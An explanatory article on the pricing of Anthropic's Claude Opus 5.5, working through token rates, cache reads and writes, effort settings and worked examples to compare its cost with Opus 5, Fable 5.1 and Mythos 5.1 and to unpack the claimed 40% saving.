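# Claude Opus 5.5: what it costs, and its place beside Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

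## What did Anthropic announce, and how is Claude billed?

Claude Opus 5.5 is a large language model, a system that reads and writes text and computer code, from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic released it on September 22, 2026, as the first of its Claude 5.5 models, and sells it mainly for long programming jobs and professional office work. People can use it in the Claude apps with a subscription. Software can also call it through an API, and Anthropic charges for this by the amount of text the model receives and produces.

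In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 for most kinds of work, and that customers pay 40% less to run it than they did for Opus 5. The 40% saving is relative to Opus 5, not Fable 5.1, which has higher input and output prices than either Opus model.

Opus 5, the direct predecessor of Opus 5.5, came out on July 24, 2026, according to the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* pitched it in much the same terms, as a model close to Fable 5 at half the price. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1, 2026, three weeks before Opus 5.5. Until Opus 5.5 came out, Fable 5.1 was the flagship for the general public, as Franzen wrote in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Mythos 5.1 is its companion. Anthropic had placed the previous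 Mythos model ahead of Opus 5 in biology research and offensive cybersecurity.

The 40% figure has conditions that do not appear in the announcement's opening lines. Anthropic's one-sentence description of the launch page adds "on typical workloads". On the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the figure is an estimate for "typical workloads billed by token". Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, a blog post from the day after the launch, reports that the announcement also specified default settings, and Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) includes the same condition. With all these conditions, the claim is that a typical job costs about 40% less than on Opus 5 if the customer pays by the token and keeps the default settings. Some press coverage omitted all the conditions, including Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026), which has only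 "40% cheaper than Opus 5" under the headline.

### Input, output and thinking

Anthropic lists Claude's prices in dollars per million tokens. A token is often a piece of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that one token is four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. A thousand words are therefore about 1,300 tokens, an average web page about 2,500, and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000.

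Input is everything the model receives with a request, including the question, any standing instructions, documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the conversation so far. It also includes text the customer didn't write, such as web search results and the 286 tokens of instructions Anthropic adds whenever a request offers Opus 5.5 a tool. Output is everything the model produces, and it costs five times as much as input on every Claude model in the price list. The rates for Opus 5.5 are $4 for input and $20 for output. Recent models have no surcharge for long requests, so a token costs the same in a 900,000-token request as in a 9,000-token one. Requests that can wait can be sent through a batch service at half price.

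A good part of the output that customers pay for may never reach the reader. The model reasons in thinking tokens before it answers and between the steps of a longer job, and Anthropic bills these tokens as output. Developers could turn thinking off on Opus 5, except at the two highest effort settings. Thinking is always on in Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, and a request that tries to disable it returns an error. Vonk notes that this affects people who send the model many small jobs, such as sorting messages into categories. Each of those calls now includes some thinking that the customer pays for, so anyone who ran Opus 5 without thinking has to recalculate the saving.

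The main control over output is the effort setting, which has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It affects the model's thinking, answers and tool calls, so a lower setting also means fewer and shorter tool calls. The setting is not a token budget, so the model will still do some thinking on a hard problem at low effort, though less than it would at a higher level. Max puts no constraint on token use.

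The default setting is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 5 and earlier Opus models. A comparison at default settings therefore runs the new model at a lower setting than the old one, which may account for part of the 40%. That is arguably the right comparison for a customer who never changes the setting, since it reflects what they will be billed. It is less helpful to a customer who had already turned Opus 5 down to medium.

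### Cache writes and cache reads

Anthropic can store the opening of a request after processing it, so that customers who send the same text again don't pay the full input price for it. This adds two more kinds of token to the bill. Storing the text, called a cache write, costs 1.25 times the input price for a copy that lasts five minutes and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. Reusing the text, called a cache read, costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a twentieth, or $0.20, on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that each use also restarts the five-minute period at no extra charge.

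On Opus 5.5, the five-minute cache saves money the first time a document is read back. Sending a document twice without a cache costs 2 times the input price, while writing it to the five-minute cache and reading it once costs 1.30 times (1.25 for the write and 0.05 for the read). The one-hour cache saves money only from the second read, because a write and one read cost 2.05 times the input price.

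However, the match must be exact from the first token onward. If anything in the stored text changes, the system has to process everything after the change again. Each model also has its own cache, so switching models in the middle of a job means paying to process the whole history again.

### One agent, three steps

Agents depend on the cache far more than short chats do. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it has to send the whole history every time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, sends the instructions, the project information and every earlier message and tool result at each turn, followed by the new material, so most of each request is identical to the one before.

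Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 has to fix a bug. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project notes. The model outputs 1,000 tokens, including its thinking and a request to open a 4,000-token file. The software then sends a second request with the original 20,000 tokens, which come from the cache, and 5,000 new tokens from the model's output and the file. The model uses another 1,000 tokens to edit the file, and the software runs the program's tests, which produce 4,000 tokens of results. The third request is therefore 30,000 tokens long, of which 25,000 come from the cache.

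| Step | Cache read | Cache write | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.120 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | $0.049 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | $0.050 |
| Total | 45,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | $0.219 |

So far the cache reads are the largest quantity and the smallest expense, at less than one cent. But their cost grows quickly, because every step re-reads all the steps before it. If the agent continues at the same pace for 100 steps, it will produce 100,000 tokens of output for $2.00, write 515,000 to the cache for about $2.58, and read 26.2 million from the cache for about $5.25, which is more than half of the bill. Between the 50th step and the 100th, the total output doubles and the total cache reads almost quadruple. Without a cache, the same 100 steps would cost $109 at the ordinary input price, instead of just under $10.

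A long pause is expensive for the same reason. If the stored copy expires near the end of this job, the next step must write about half a million tokens again, which costs roughly $2.50, compared with about 10 cents to read them. Claude Code can limit the growth by replacing the history with a summary, so the agent re-reads a much shorter text.

Vonk reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cost of agentic and coding work to cache reads, which fits the invented job above. On its product page, Anthropic calls them only "a large share" of the cost of long-running agentic work. The proportion depends on the length of the job. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, the tokens cost 62.5 cents without caching, or 44.5 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads. These totals exclude a small hourly fee for running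 the session, and the calculation doesn't include a charge for writing tokens to the cache. Output costs 37.5 cents in both cases and the cache reads cost only 2 cents, so even a steep cut in the cache-read price would barely reduce that bill.

### Price per token and cost per task

The list gives a price per token. The cost per task is what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the price of that kind and adding the results. A new model can change both the prices and the token counts, and not always in the same direction.

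If a hypothetical model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 100,000 of them to write a report, the report costs $1.00, ignoring input. If its successor costs $8 per million, a 20% cut, but thinks for longer and uses 150,000 tokens, the report costs $1.20, or 20% more. With a 20% price cut, the saving disappears once the new model uses 25% more tokens than the old one.

Anthropic's 40% claim is about cost per task. Opus 5.5 has lower prices than Opus 5, and Anthropic says it also uses fewer tokens on a typical task. But Digital Matters reports that at max effort, Opus 5.5 costs more to run than Opus 5 despite its lower prices.

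All of this applies to customers who pay by the token, mainly developers and companies that use the API. Subscribers to plans such as Pro and Max pay a flat fee and work within usage limits, so a lower token price does not reduce what they pay. Higher effort still uses more tokens and brings them to their limits sooner, according to Anthropic's help pages. At the launch, Anthropic kept subscription prices the same and raised the limits on use within any five-hour period.

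## Is Opus 5.5 20% or 60% cheaper than Fable 5.1?

Opus 5.5 is 60% cheaper than Fable 5.1 for input, output and cache writes, but only 20% cheaper for cache reads. The 20% cut in input and output prices that Anthropic advertised at launch is relative to Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 use the same number of tokens on a job, the total saving is between 20% and 60%, and probably about half for most work.

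### The price list

The table gives list prices, in dollars per million tokens, for customers who use Anthropic's API directly. The Opus 5.5 prices come from Anthropic's pricing page. The others also appear in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on August 31, three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out.

| | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 against Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1 |
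|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 | −20% | −60% |
| Output | $20.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 | −20% | −60% |
| Cache write, five minutes | $5.00 | $6.25 | $12.50 | −20% | −60% |
| Cache write, one hour | $8.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | −20% | −60% |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.25 | −60% | −20% |
| Batch input | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 | −20% | −60% |
| Batch output | $10.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 | −20% | −60% |

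Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a column because all their prices are the same, so the price comparisons with Fable 5.1 below also apply to Mythos 5.1. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, cutting cache read prices* that they are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1*, only organizations that have passed one of the company's verification programs can use the Mythos version.

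Anthropic prices output, cache writes and batch requests at the same multiples of the input price on all four models, so the 60% gap in input price applies to them too. Cache reads are the exception, costing a fortieth of the input price on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a tenth on Opus 5. Fable 5.1's input price is 2.5 times that of Opus 5.5, but its cache-read multiplier is half as large, so its cache reads cost only 1.25 times as much.

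The batch discount also applies to cached tokens. The rate card lists batch cache reads at 25 cents on Opus 5 and 12.5 cents on Fable 5.1, and halving the standard rate gives 10 cents on Opus 5.5. Even with the batch discount, Fable 5.1 costs more for input and output ($5 and $25) than Opus 5.5 does without it ($4 and $20). Fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5.

Customers who need the processing to stay in the United States pay 10% more. On its product page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic mentions this surcharge only for input and output, but according to the pricing page it covers cache writes and cache reads too. The US-only prices for input, output and cache reads are:

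- $4.40, $22 and $0.22 on Opus 5.5
- $5.50, $27.50 and $0.55 on Opus 5
- $11, $55 and $0.275 on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The percentage gaps between the models stay the same, and Opus 5.5 with the surcharge is still cheaper than Opus 5 without it. Large customers can negotiate discounts on any of these prices, so their gaps may differ.

### Why the two percentages are easy to confuse

On its product page, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's input and output rates of $4 and $20 as "20% below Opus 5". The launch announcement compares performance with Fable 5.1 but cost with Opus 5, so a quick reader may wrongly conclude that Opus 5.5's input and output prices are 20% or 40% lower than Fable 5.1's.

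The two comparisons are also easy to confuse because they produce the same two percentages in reverse. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output, and 60% less for cache reads. Compared with Fable 5.1, it costs 60% less for input and output, and 20% less for cache reads. A percentage is ambiguous unless it is given with both the older model and the kind of token.

Press reports that seem to conflict are mostly making different comparisons. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, correctly gives 20% as the reduction from Opus 5's rates and 60% as the cut in cache reads. The headline of Journal du Net's *Anthropic dégaine Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the new model as strong as Fable 5.1 and 60% cheaper, while the summary underneath puts its cost about 40% below that of Opus 5. Vonk's headline, "Fable-level work for less than half the token price",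 also compares the model with Fable 5.1, since Opus 5.5's $4 is 40% of Fable 5.1's $10.

Franzen's article describes the same price gap in two ways. In the headline, Opus 5.5 has a "60% cheaper API price", and in the text, Fable 5.1 is "150% more expensive". The difference is $6 per million input tokens, which is 60% of Fable 5.1's $10 and 150% of Opus 5.5's $4. Similarly, the 5-cent difference in cache reads makes Opus 5.5 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 25% more expensive than Opus 5.5.

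Franzen's headline is accurate for everything except cache reads. The article also includes a table of models from many companies, which adds each model's input price to its output price. Opus 5.5 comes to $24 and Fable 5.1 to $60, again a gap of 60%. The table leaves out cache reads, so it is a poor guide for anyone who runs agents.

### One agent session on three models

Suppose an agent takes about 40 steps, and its history grows steadily to half a million tokens. Over the session it reads 10 million tokens from the cache, writes 500,000 to the five-minute cache, sends 50,000 as ordinary input and produces 100,000 as output. If all three models used these quantities, the bills would be as follows.

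| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 10,000,000 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cache writes | 500,000 | $3.13 | $2.50 | $6.25 |
| Uncached input | 50,000 | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Output | 100,000 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | 10,650,000 | $10.88 | $6.70 | $14.25 |

Opus 5.5 costs $7.55, or 53%, less than Fable 5.1. It is also 38% cheaper than Opus 5 here, before any reduction in the number of tokens. If the agent paused often and needed the one-hour cache, the bills would rise to $8.20 on Opus 5.5 and $18.00 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 54%.

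Cache reads make up 94% of the tokens in this session but only 18% of the Fable 5.1 bill. Switching to Opus 5.5 takes 20% off that part and 60% off the rest. In general, if *s* is the share of the Fable 5.1 bill that goes on cache reads, then

saving = 60% − 40% × *s*

The saving ranges from 60% when there are no cache reads (*s* = 0) to 20% when cache reads make up the entire bill (*s* = 1). The next table shows how the saving falls as the number of cache reads rises and the other quantities in the session stay fixed.

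| Cache reads | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving, Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.88 | $4.70 | $11.75 | 60% |
| 10 million | $10.88 | $6.70 | $14.25 | 53% |
| 25 million | $18.38 | $9.70 | $18.00 | 46% |
| 50 million | $30.88 | $14.70 | $24.25 | 39% |
| 100 million | $55.88 | $24.70 | $36.75 | 33% |
| 500 million | $255.88 | $104.70 | $136.75 | 23% |

The bottom of the table is not very realistic. To read 500 million tokens from a cache of 500,000, an agent would have to read the whole cache 1,000 times, and with 100,000 tokens of output it could produce an average of only 100 tokens per step. Real agents that run for longer also write more to the cache and produce more output, which keeps the saving higher. A job comes nearer to the 20% end when it involves a long series of short questions about a very large, fixed context, such as the code of a whole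 program.

The cache is worth using even though it reduces the percentage saving. Without it, the saving on the 10-million-read session would be exactly 60%, but the Opus 5.5 bill would be $44.20 instead of $6.70. The saving in dollars also grows with cache reads, from $7.05 with none to $12.05 with 100 million, even though the percentage falls.

Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable 5.1 for every kind of token, so it can cost more on a job only if it uses more tokens. In the 10-million-read session, it would need slightly more than twice as many tokens of every kind to reach Fable 5.1's $14.25.

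### How Fable 5.1 came to undercut Opus 5

Opus models used to be far more expensive. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 cost $15 for input, $75 for output and $1.50 for cache reads. In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at $5 for input and $25 for output, a cut of two-thirds, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. The price of cache reads fell by the same proportion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the lower price as a way to open Opus-level capabilities to more users.

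Anthropic then kept the same prices for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but from Opus 4.6 onward the standard price covers requests of up to a million tokens. The rate card lists Opus 4.5 only for requests of up to 200,000. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the list price for the first time in ten months. Opus 5.5's input and output cost 73% less than Opus 4.1's, and its cache reads cost 87% less.

Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July at "half the price" of Fable 5, the model that Fable 5.1 replaced. That was exactly true for every kind of token, including cache reads, which cost $0.50 on Opus 5 and $1.00 on Fable 5.

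It stopped being true on September 1, when Fable 5.1 came out. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*, Anthropic left the input, output and cache-write prices unchanged and cut cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25. Fable 5.1 then cost half as much as Opus 5 for cache reads and still twice as much for everything else.

Constantin reported that the change was supposed to save about 25% on typical workloads and up to 45% on agentic ones. A 75% cut in the price of cache reads would save that much if they made up roughly a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of an agentic one, assuming the estimates don't also reflect a difference in the number of tokens. In the 10-million-read session, cache reads would have been 46% of the bill on Fable 5, and the cut would have reduced the total from $21.75 to $14.25, or by 34%, which is about midway between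 the two estimates.

The estimates also help narrow down the saving from Opus 5.5. If cache reads were a third of a workload's Fable 5 bill, they are 11% of its Fable 5.1 bill, and Opus 5.5 is 56% cheaper than Fable 5.1. If they were 60% of the Fable 5 bill, they are 27% of the Fable 5.1 bill, and Opus 5.5 is 49% cheaper. So if Anthropic's picture of its customers' work is about right, and the two models use similar numbers of tokens, roughly half is a better estimate of the saving than 20% or 60%.

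TechSpot also reports Anthropic's remark that cached material can be half or more of the tokens in certain long tasks. Because cached tokens are so cheap, their share of the bill is much smaller than their share of the tokens. In the 10-million-read session, they are 94% of the tokens but less than half of the bill on all three models.

After the September cut, the flagship, Fable 5.1, could cost less to run than Opus 5, the model below it. Cache reads that cost a dollar on Opus 5 cost 50 cents on Fable 5.1, while anything else that costs a dollar on Opus 5 costs two dollars on Fable 5.1. The two bills are equal when cache reads make up two-thirds of the Opus 5 bill, and Fable 5.1 is cheaper when they make up more. In the session above, the bills are equal at 23.5 million cache reads, at about $17.63 each. The 100-step debugging job in the previous section, which had 26.2 million cache reads,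 would have cost $18.84 on Opus 5 and $18.00 on Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 probably did not often cost less than Opus 5. Even on a workload that got the full 45% reduction, cache reads would have been 60% of the Opus 5 bill, and Fable 5.1 would still have cost 10% more. Only sessions that relied on the cache more heavily than that would have been cheaper on Fable 5.1. Such sessions seem possible, since Ramp, one of the early customers TechSpot mentions, ran Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a single machine-learning task. In early September, a developer with a job like that had a good reason to choose Fable 5.1, which was both more capable and cheaper for that work.

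Opus 5.5 ended this three weeks later by cutting the price of Opus cache reads to $0.20, just below Fable 5.1's. That advantage has since disappeared, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $0.20 price for Fable 5.1's successor, along with lower input and output prices of $8 and $40.

### Does a token mean the same thing on each model?

All these comparisons assume that a given text contains the same number of tokens on each model. That is true if the models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If the cheaper model's tokenizer split the same text into 10% more tokens, a 20% lower price per token would save the customer only 12%, and a 60% lower price would save 56%.

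Anthropic's pricing page does not state whether Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 share a tokenizer, but its token counts for standard tool definitions offer some indirect evidence. The definitions developers must send to let Claude operate a computer add about 4,500 tokens to a request. Anthropic lists exceptions for certain models, including Opus 5 at about 4,520, but none for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. The definitions for using a web browser add about 6,600 tokens, or 6,610 on Opus 5. These differences are below half a percent and may come from the short instructions Anthropic adds to such requests, which vary slightly by model.

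These counts make a large difference between the three tokenizers unlikely. There could still be a smaller difference, or one that appears only in certain kinds of text, because the counts cover only tool definitions, which may not be representative of Japanese prose or spreadsheets, for example.

Comparisons with older Opus models are less reliable. The definition of another standard tool, which lets Claude run commands on a computer, takes 244 tokens on Opus 4.6 and earlier models and 325 on Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Anthropic may have lengthened the definition, or the newer models may split the same text into a third more tokens. If the newer models do, a page of text became more expensive to process between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though the list price stayed at $5 and $25. The 73% price drop since Opus 4.1 would then overstate how much cheaper the same page has become.

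Customers can check this for their own material before they switch. Anthropic's token-counting service estimates the size of a request in advance, so they can submit the same documents for each model and compare the counts.

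## Where does the 40% saving over Opus 5 come from?

Lower prices probably account for most of the saving. Anthropic attributes it to Opus 5.5 costing less per token than Opus 5 and using fewer tokens per task. How much each contributes depends on the share of the bill that goes on cache reads, because Anthropic cut their price by 60% and every other price by 20%. In a long agent session, the price cuts alone can save 40% or more. In a chat that makes little use of the cache, they save about 20%, and the rest has to come from using fewer tokens.

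### The two factors

Suppose a job costs $100 on Opus 5, with $50 for cache reads and $50 for everything else. If Opus 5.5 uses the same tokens, the cache reads cost $20 and everything else costs $40. The total is $60, a 40% saving without any reduction in tokens.

In general, if *s* is the share of the Opus 5 bill that goes on cache reads, the same tokens on Opus 5.5 cost this fraction of the old bill:

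0.4 × *s* + 0.8 × (1 − *s*) = 0.8 − 0.4 × *s*

Cache writes belong with "everything else" because their price also fell by 20%.

The second factor, *t*, is the number of tokens Opus 5.5 uses on a task divided by the number Opus 5 uses. If every kind of token rises or falls in the same proportion, then

cost on Opus 5.5 ÷ cost on Opus 5 = *t* × (0.8 − 0.4 × *s*)

For a 40% saving, the result has to be 0.6. The table shows what that requires and how many extra tokens would cancel the saving.

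| Cache reads' share of the Opus 5 bill (*s*) | Cost of the same tokens on Opus 5.5 | Saving from prices alone | Change in tokens for a 40% saving | Change in tokens for no saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | −25% | +25% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 30% | −14% | +43% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | none | +67% |
| 0.67 | 53% | 47% | +13% | +88% |

With no caching, token use has to fall by a quarter to save 40%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. When cache reads make up two-thirds of the bill, Opus 5.5 could use 13% more tokens than Opus 5 and still cost 40% less.

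Token use also changed the cost per task of two other Claude models that kept their predecessors' prices. Opus 4.7 had the same base rates as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released six days after Opus 5.5, has the same prices as Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) claims that it saves up to 30% per task, which can only come from using fewer tokens.

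### How much of a bill goes on cache reads?

According to Vonk, Anthropic says cache reads make up more than half the cost of agentic and coding work. For such work, *s* is therefore above 0.5, and the price cuts alone would save more than 40%.

One developer's records support this. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) analyzed ten days of Claude Code transcripts. Across 8,002 turns on Fable 5, cache reads made up 67% of the cost, cache writes about 20% and output 12%.

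The 67% is cache reads' share of spending, which is what the formula requires, because paddo priced every turn at Anthropic's list rates. The post's other numbers are consistent with this. The average turn cost 42 cents and produced 990 output tokens, which at $50 per million cost about 5 cents, or 12% of the total. At 67%, cache reads cost 28 cents, or roughly 280,000 tokens per turn at Fable 5's price of $1 per million. Their share of tokens would be about 97%.

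The estimated saving depends heavily on whether these percentages are shares of cost or of tokens. If cache reads were 67% of the tokens, cache writes 20% and output 12%, cache reads would make up only 7% of an Opus 5 bill, and the price cuts would save 23% instead of 47%.

The 67% comes from Fable 5, but the share would be the same on Opus 5 if that model used the same mix of tokens for the same work, because every Fable 5 price was exactly double the Opus 5 price. A share of a Fable 5.1 bill would not carry over, because that model's cache reads are much cheaper relative to its other prices. If the token mix is the same, paddo's average turn would have cost 21 cents on Opus 5 and would cost about 11 cents on Opus 5.5.

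A smaller sample in the same post gives a lower figure. paddo's 1,245 turns on Fable 5.1 cost 26 cents each and would have cost 45 cents at Fable 5's cache-read price. The 75% cut in that price saved about 43% of the bill, so cache reads must have been about 57% of the bill at the old price. Both samples come from one person, whose agent re-read a very long history at each turn.

Other estimates are higher still. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, cites Martin Alderson's model of a 100-turn session that starts with 60,000 tokens of context, in which cache reads make up about 76% of an Opus 5 bill. Diogo also simulated recorded programming sessions from a public Nvidia dataset at Fable 5 prices, and output was only 9 to 18% of the cost.

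These figures depend on how often the cache works. In Diogo's simulation, the whole dataset costs $1.07 million if the agent finds all its earlier text in the cache, and $1.97 million at the 89% success rate that one team reported for Claude Code. (Others have measured 95%.) Each miss also lowers *s*, because the customer pays for a cache write or ordinary input instead of a cheaper cache read. If Alderson's session had perfect caching, turning 11% of its cache reads into five-minute cache writes would almost double the bill, lower *s* from 0.76 to about 0.34, and reduce the price cuts' saving from 50% to 34%.

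OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has much broader data. In September 2026, roughly 87% of the tokens that agents used on the service were cached input, 12% were new input and 1% were output. At Opus 5 prices, that makes *s* about 0.34, or 0.30 if the agents wrote all the new input to the cache. This is about half the *s* in paddo's sessions, where 97% of tokens were cached, because a new token costs at least ten times as much as a cached one. When people rather than agents used the models, new input was more than half of the tokens and output about 12%, so *s* was 0.03 at most.

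Anthropic's savings estimates for Fable 5.1 imply that cache reads made up about a third of a typical Fable 5 bill and up to 60% of an agentic one, as the previous section showed. The same shares apply to Opus 5.

| Work | *s* | Saving from prices alone | Change in tokens for a 40% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using models through OpenRouter | at most 0.03 | 21% | −24% |
| Typical work, from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 estimate | 0.33 | 33% | −10% |
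| Agents using models through OpenRouter | 0.34 | 34% | −10% |
| paddo's turns on Fable 5.1, at Fable 5 prices | 0.57 | 43% | +5% |
| Agentic work, from Anthropic's highest Fable 5.1 estimate | 0.60 | 44% | +7% |
| paddo's turns on Fable 5 | 0.67 | 47% | +13% |
| Alderson's modeled session, cited by Diogo | 0.76 | 50% | +21% |

The OpenRouter figures are the only ones here that cover many customers, but they combine models from many companies, some of which cache less well than Claude. The individual sessions used Claude, but they were long, and cache reads make up a larger share of the bill in long sessions than in short ones. Customers can calculate their own figure, which is more useful than any of these, by multiplying their number of cached tokens by $0.50 per million and dividing by their total Opus 5 bill.

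The price cuts can save at most 60%, and only when the whole bill is for cache reads. In *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, suwa_nobu saved 59% by repeating a short job whose input was already in the cache.

### The lower default effort

Anthropic's specifications confirm that default effort dropped from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the range, is the only other current model that starts at medium. Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 start at high. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* called high effort "the best overall balance of quality and user experience" for that model.

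Digital Matters attributes most of the saving beyond 20% to this change. A 40% saving requires another 20 percentage points. By the formula, the deeper cut in cache reads supplies 40 × *s* of them, so lower token use has to supply the other 20 − 40 × *s*. Lower token use therefore supplies most of the extra saving only when *s* is below 0.25.

So Digital Matters is probably right about chats, single documents and other work that seldom reuses its input. With no cache reads, all 20 points have to come from using fewer tokens. But at the typical cache-read share of one-third that Anthropic's earlier estimate implies, cheaper cache reads supply about 13 points and lower token use only 7. At one-half or more, the price cuts alone reach 40%. Elsewhere in the article, Digital Matters does note that the cache will save customers who keep sending the same long prompt well over 20%.

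Even when most of the extra saving comes from using fewer tokens, the new default may not be the only reason, because Opus 5.5 may also need fewer tokens than Opus 5 at the same setting. A comparison at default settings can't separate the two effects. That would take a test of both models on the same tasks, first at medium and then at high. Opus 5.5 doesn't use fewer tokens at every setting, however. At max effort, Digital Matters reports about 119,000 tokens per task for Opus 5.5 and 73,000 for Opus 5.

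For agents, how much lower effort saves depends on whether it reduces the number of steps. Output was only 12% of paddo's Fable 5 bill, so halving it would directly save 6%. But lower effort also tends to mean fewer tool calls, and each step skipped avoids another reading of the whole history. If the 100-step debugging job from the first section took 90 steps, its cache reads would fall by 19% and its Opus 5.5 bill would fall by more than 14%, from $9.82 to $8.40.

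Customers who already ran Opus 5 at medium effort gain nothing from the new default, but they still get the full benefit of the price cuts and of any reduction in tokens at the same setting. There may be many of them, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic's prompting guide for Opus 5 recommended using low and medium effort widely. Customers who chose high effort on Opus 5 and keep it on Opus 5.5 also miss the saving from lower effort.

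paddo mentions a case that shows how hard the causes are to separate. Marcus Moretti, of the company Every, ran Fable 5.1 at medium effort as an agent in the messaging app Slack, and found that it did the same work as Opus 5 with about half the tokens. That could reflect a more efficient model, a lower effort setting or both, and Fable 5.1 is in any case a different model from Opus 5.5.

### Anthropic's examples of lower token use

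According to Vonk, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase for an early tester in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Opus 5.5 therefore used 60% fewer tokens, so *t* was 0.4. If all kinds of token fell in the same proportion, it would have cost 68% less than Opus 5 if there were no cache reads, and 79% less if cache reads were two-thirds of the Opus 5 bill. A saving near 79% is more likely on a job that lasts for hours, because agents then re-read so much. The difference in running time was even larger, nearly seven to one, but customers who pay by the token are not charged for the model's time.

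The audit is weak evidence about ordinary work. It involved one tester and one codebase, and Anthropic chose which examples to publish. Vonk's account omits the effort settings, the number of attempts and the kinds of token, and doesn't compare the quality of the fixes. An agent can also make a mistake early in a long run and waste hours, so a second attempt with Opus 5 might have produced a quite different ratio. A 60% fall in token use would save at least 68% at the new prices, so it can't be typical if the typical saving is 40%.

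Anthropic also ran an internal test in which Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each translated HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, from C to Rust. Opus 5.5 took 9.5 hours and cost 51% less than Fable 5.1, which took 12 hours. The test didn't include Opus 5, so it doesn't directly support the claim about that model. The lower cost doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 used fewer tokens, either. With equal token use, it would still cost 51% less if cache reads made up about 22% of the Fable 5.1 bill, which is plausible for a long programming job.

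The Anthropic announcement gives a third example, a 680,000-line code migration that a tester completed in less than a day. Anthropic compares this with the weeks an engineering team would have needed, so customers can't learn from it how the cost compares with that of Opus 5.

### What is a typical workload?

Anthropic has given only an outline of where the 40% figure comes from. suwa_nobu quotes the announcement as attributing it to the company's own tests, and points out that Anthropic defines neither "default settings" nor "typical workloads". The documentation largely clarifies the default settings, at least for effort, but "typical workloads" remains undefined.

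The product page applies the 40% saving to Claude Code, the Claude apps and the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. These cover work ranging from short questions to agents that run for hours. But the page doesn't list the tasks or give the share of agentic work, the share of cache reads, the size of the fall in token use or how much the saving varied from task to task. Customers could work out how much of the 40% came from prices if they knew just the share of cache reads.

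If the typical saving is 40% and part of it comes from using fewer tokens, cache reads must make up less than half of the typical Opus 5 bill. If they made up half, the price cuts alone would save 40%. This holds whichever kind of token Opus 5.5 saves, as long as it doesn't use more of another kind. The typical workload therefore seems to rely less on the cache than paddo's sessions do, and less than agentic and coding work, where Anthropic reportedly says cache reads are most of the cost.

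If all kinds of token fell in the same proportion, token use fell by at most 25%, the drop needed for a 40% saving with no cache reads. Anthropic's earlier estimate for Fable 5.1 suggests a fall of about 10%, if the company meant the same thing by "typical" in both announcements. A company that mainly runs long programming agents should then save more than 40% at the default settings, as long as its token use does not rise. One that mostly sends new text and rarely reuses it would save 28% with the same 10% fall in tokens.

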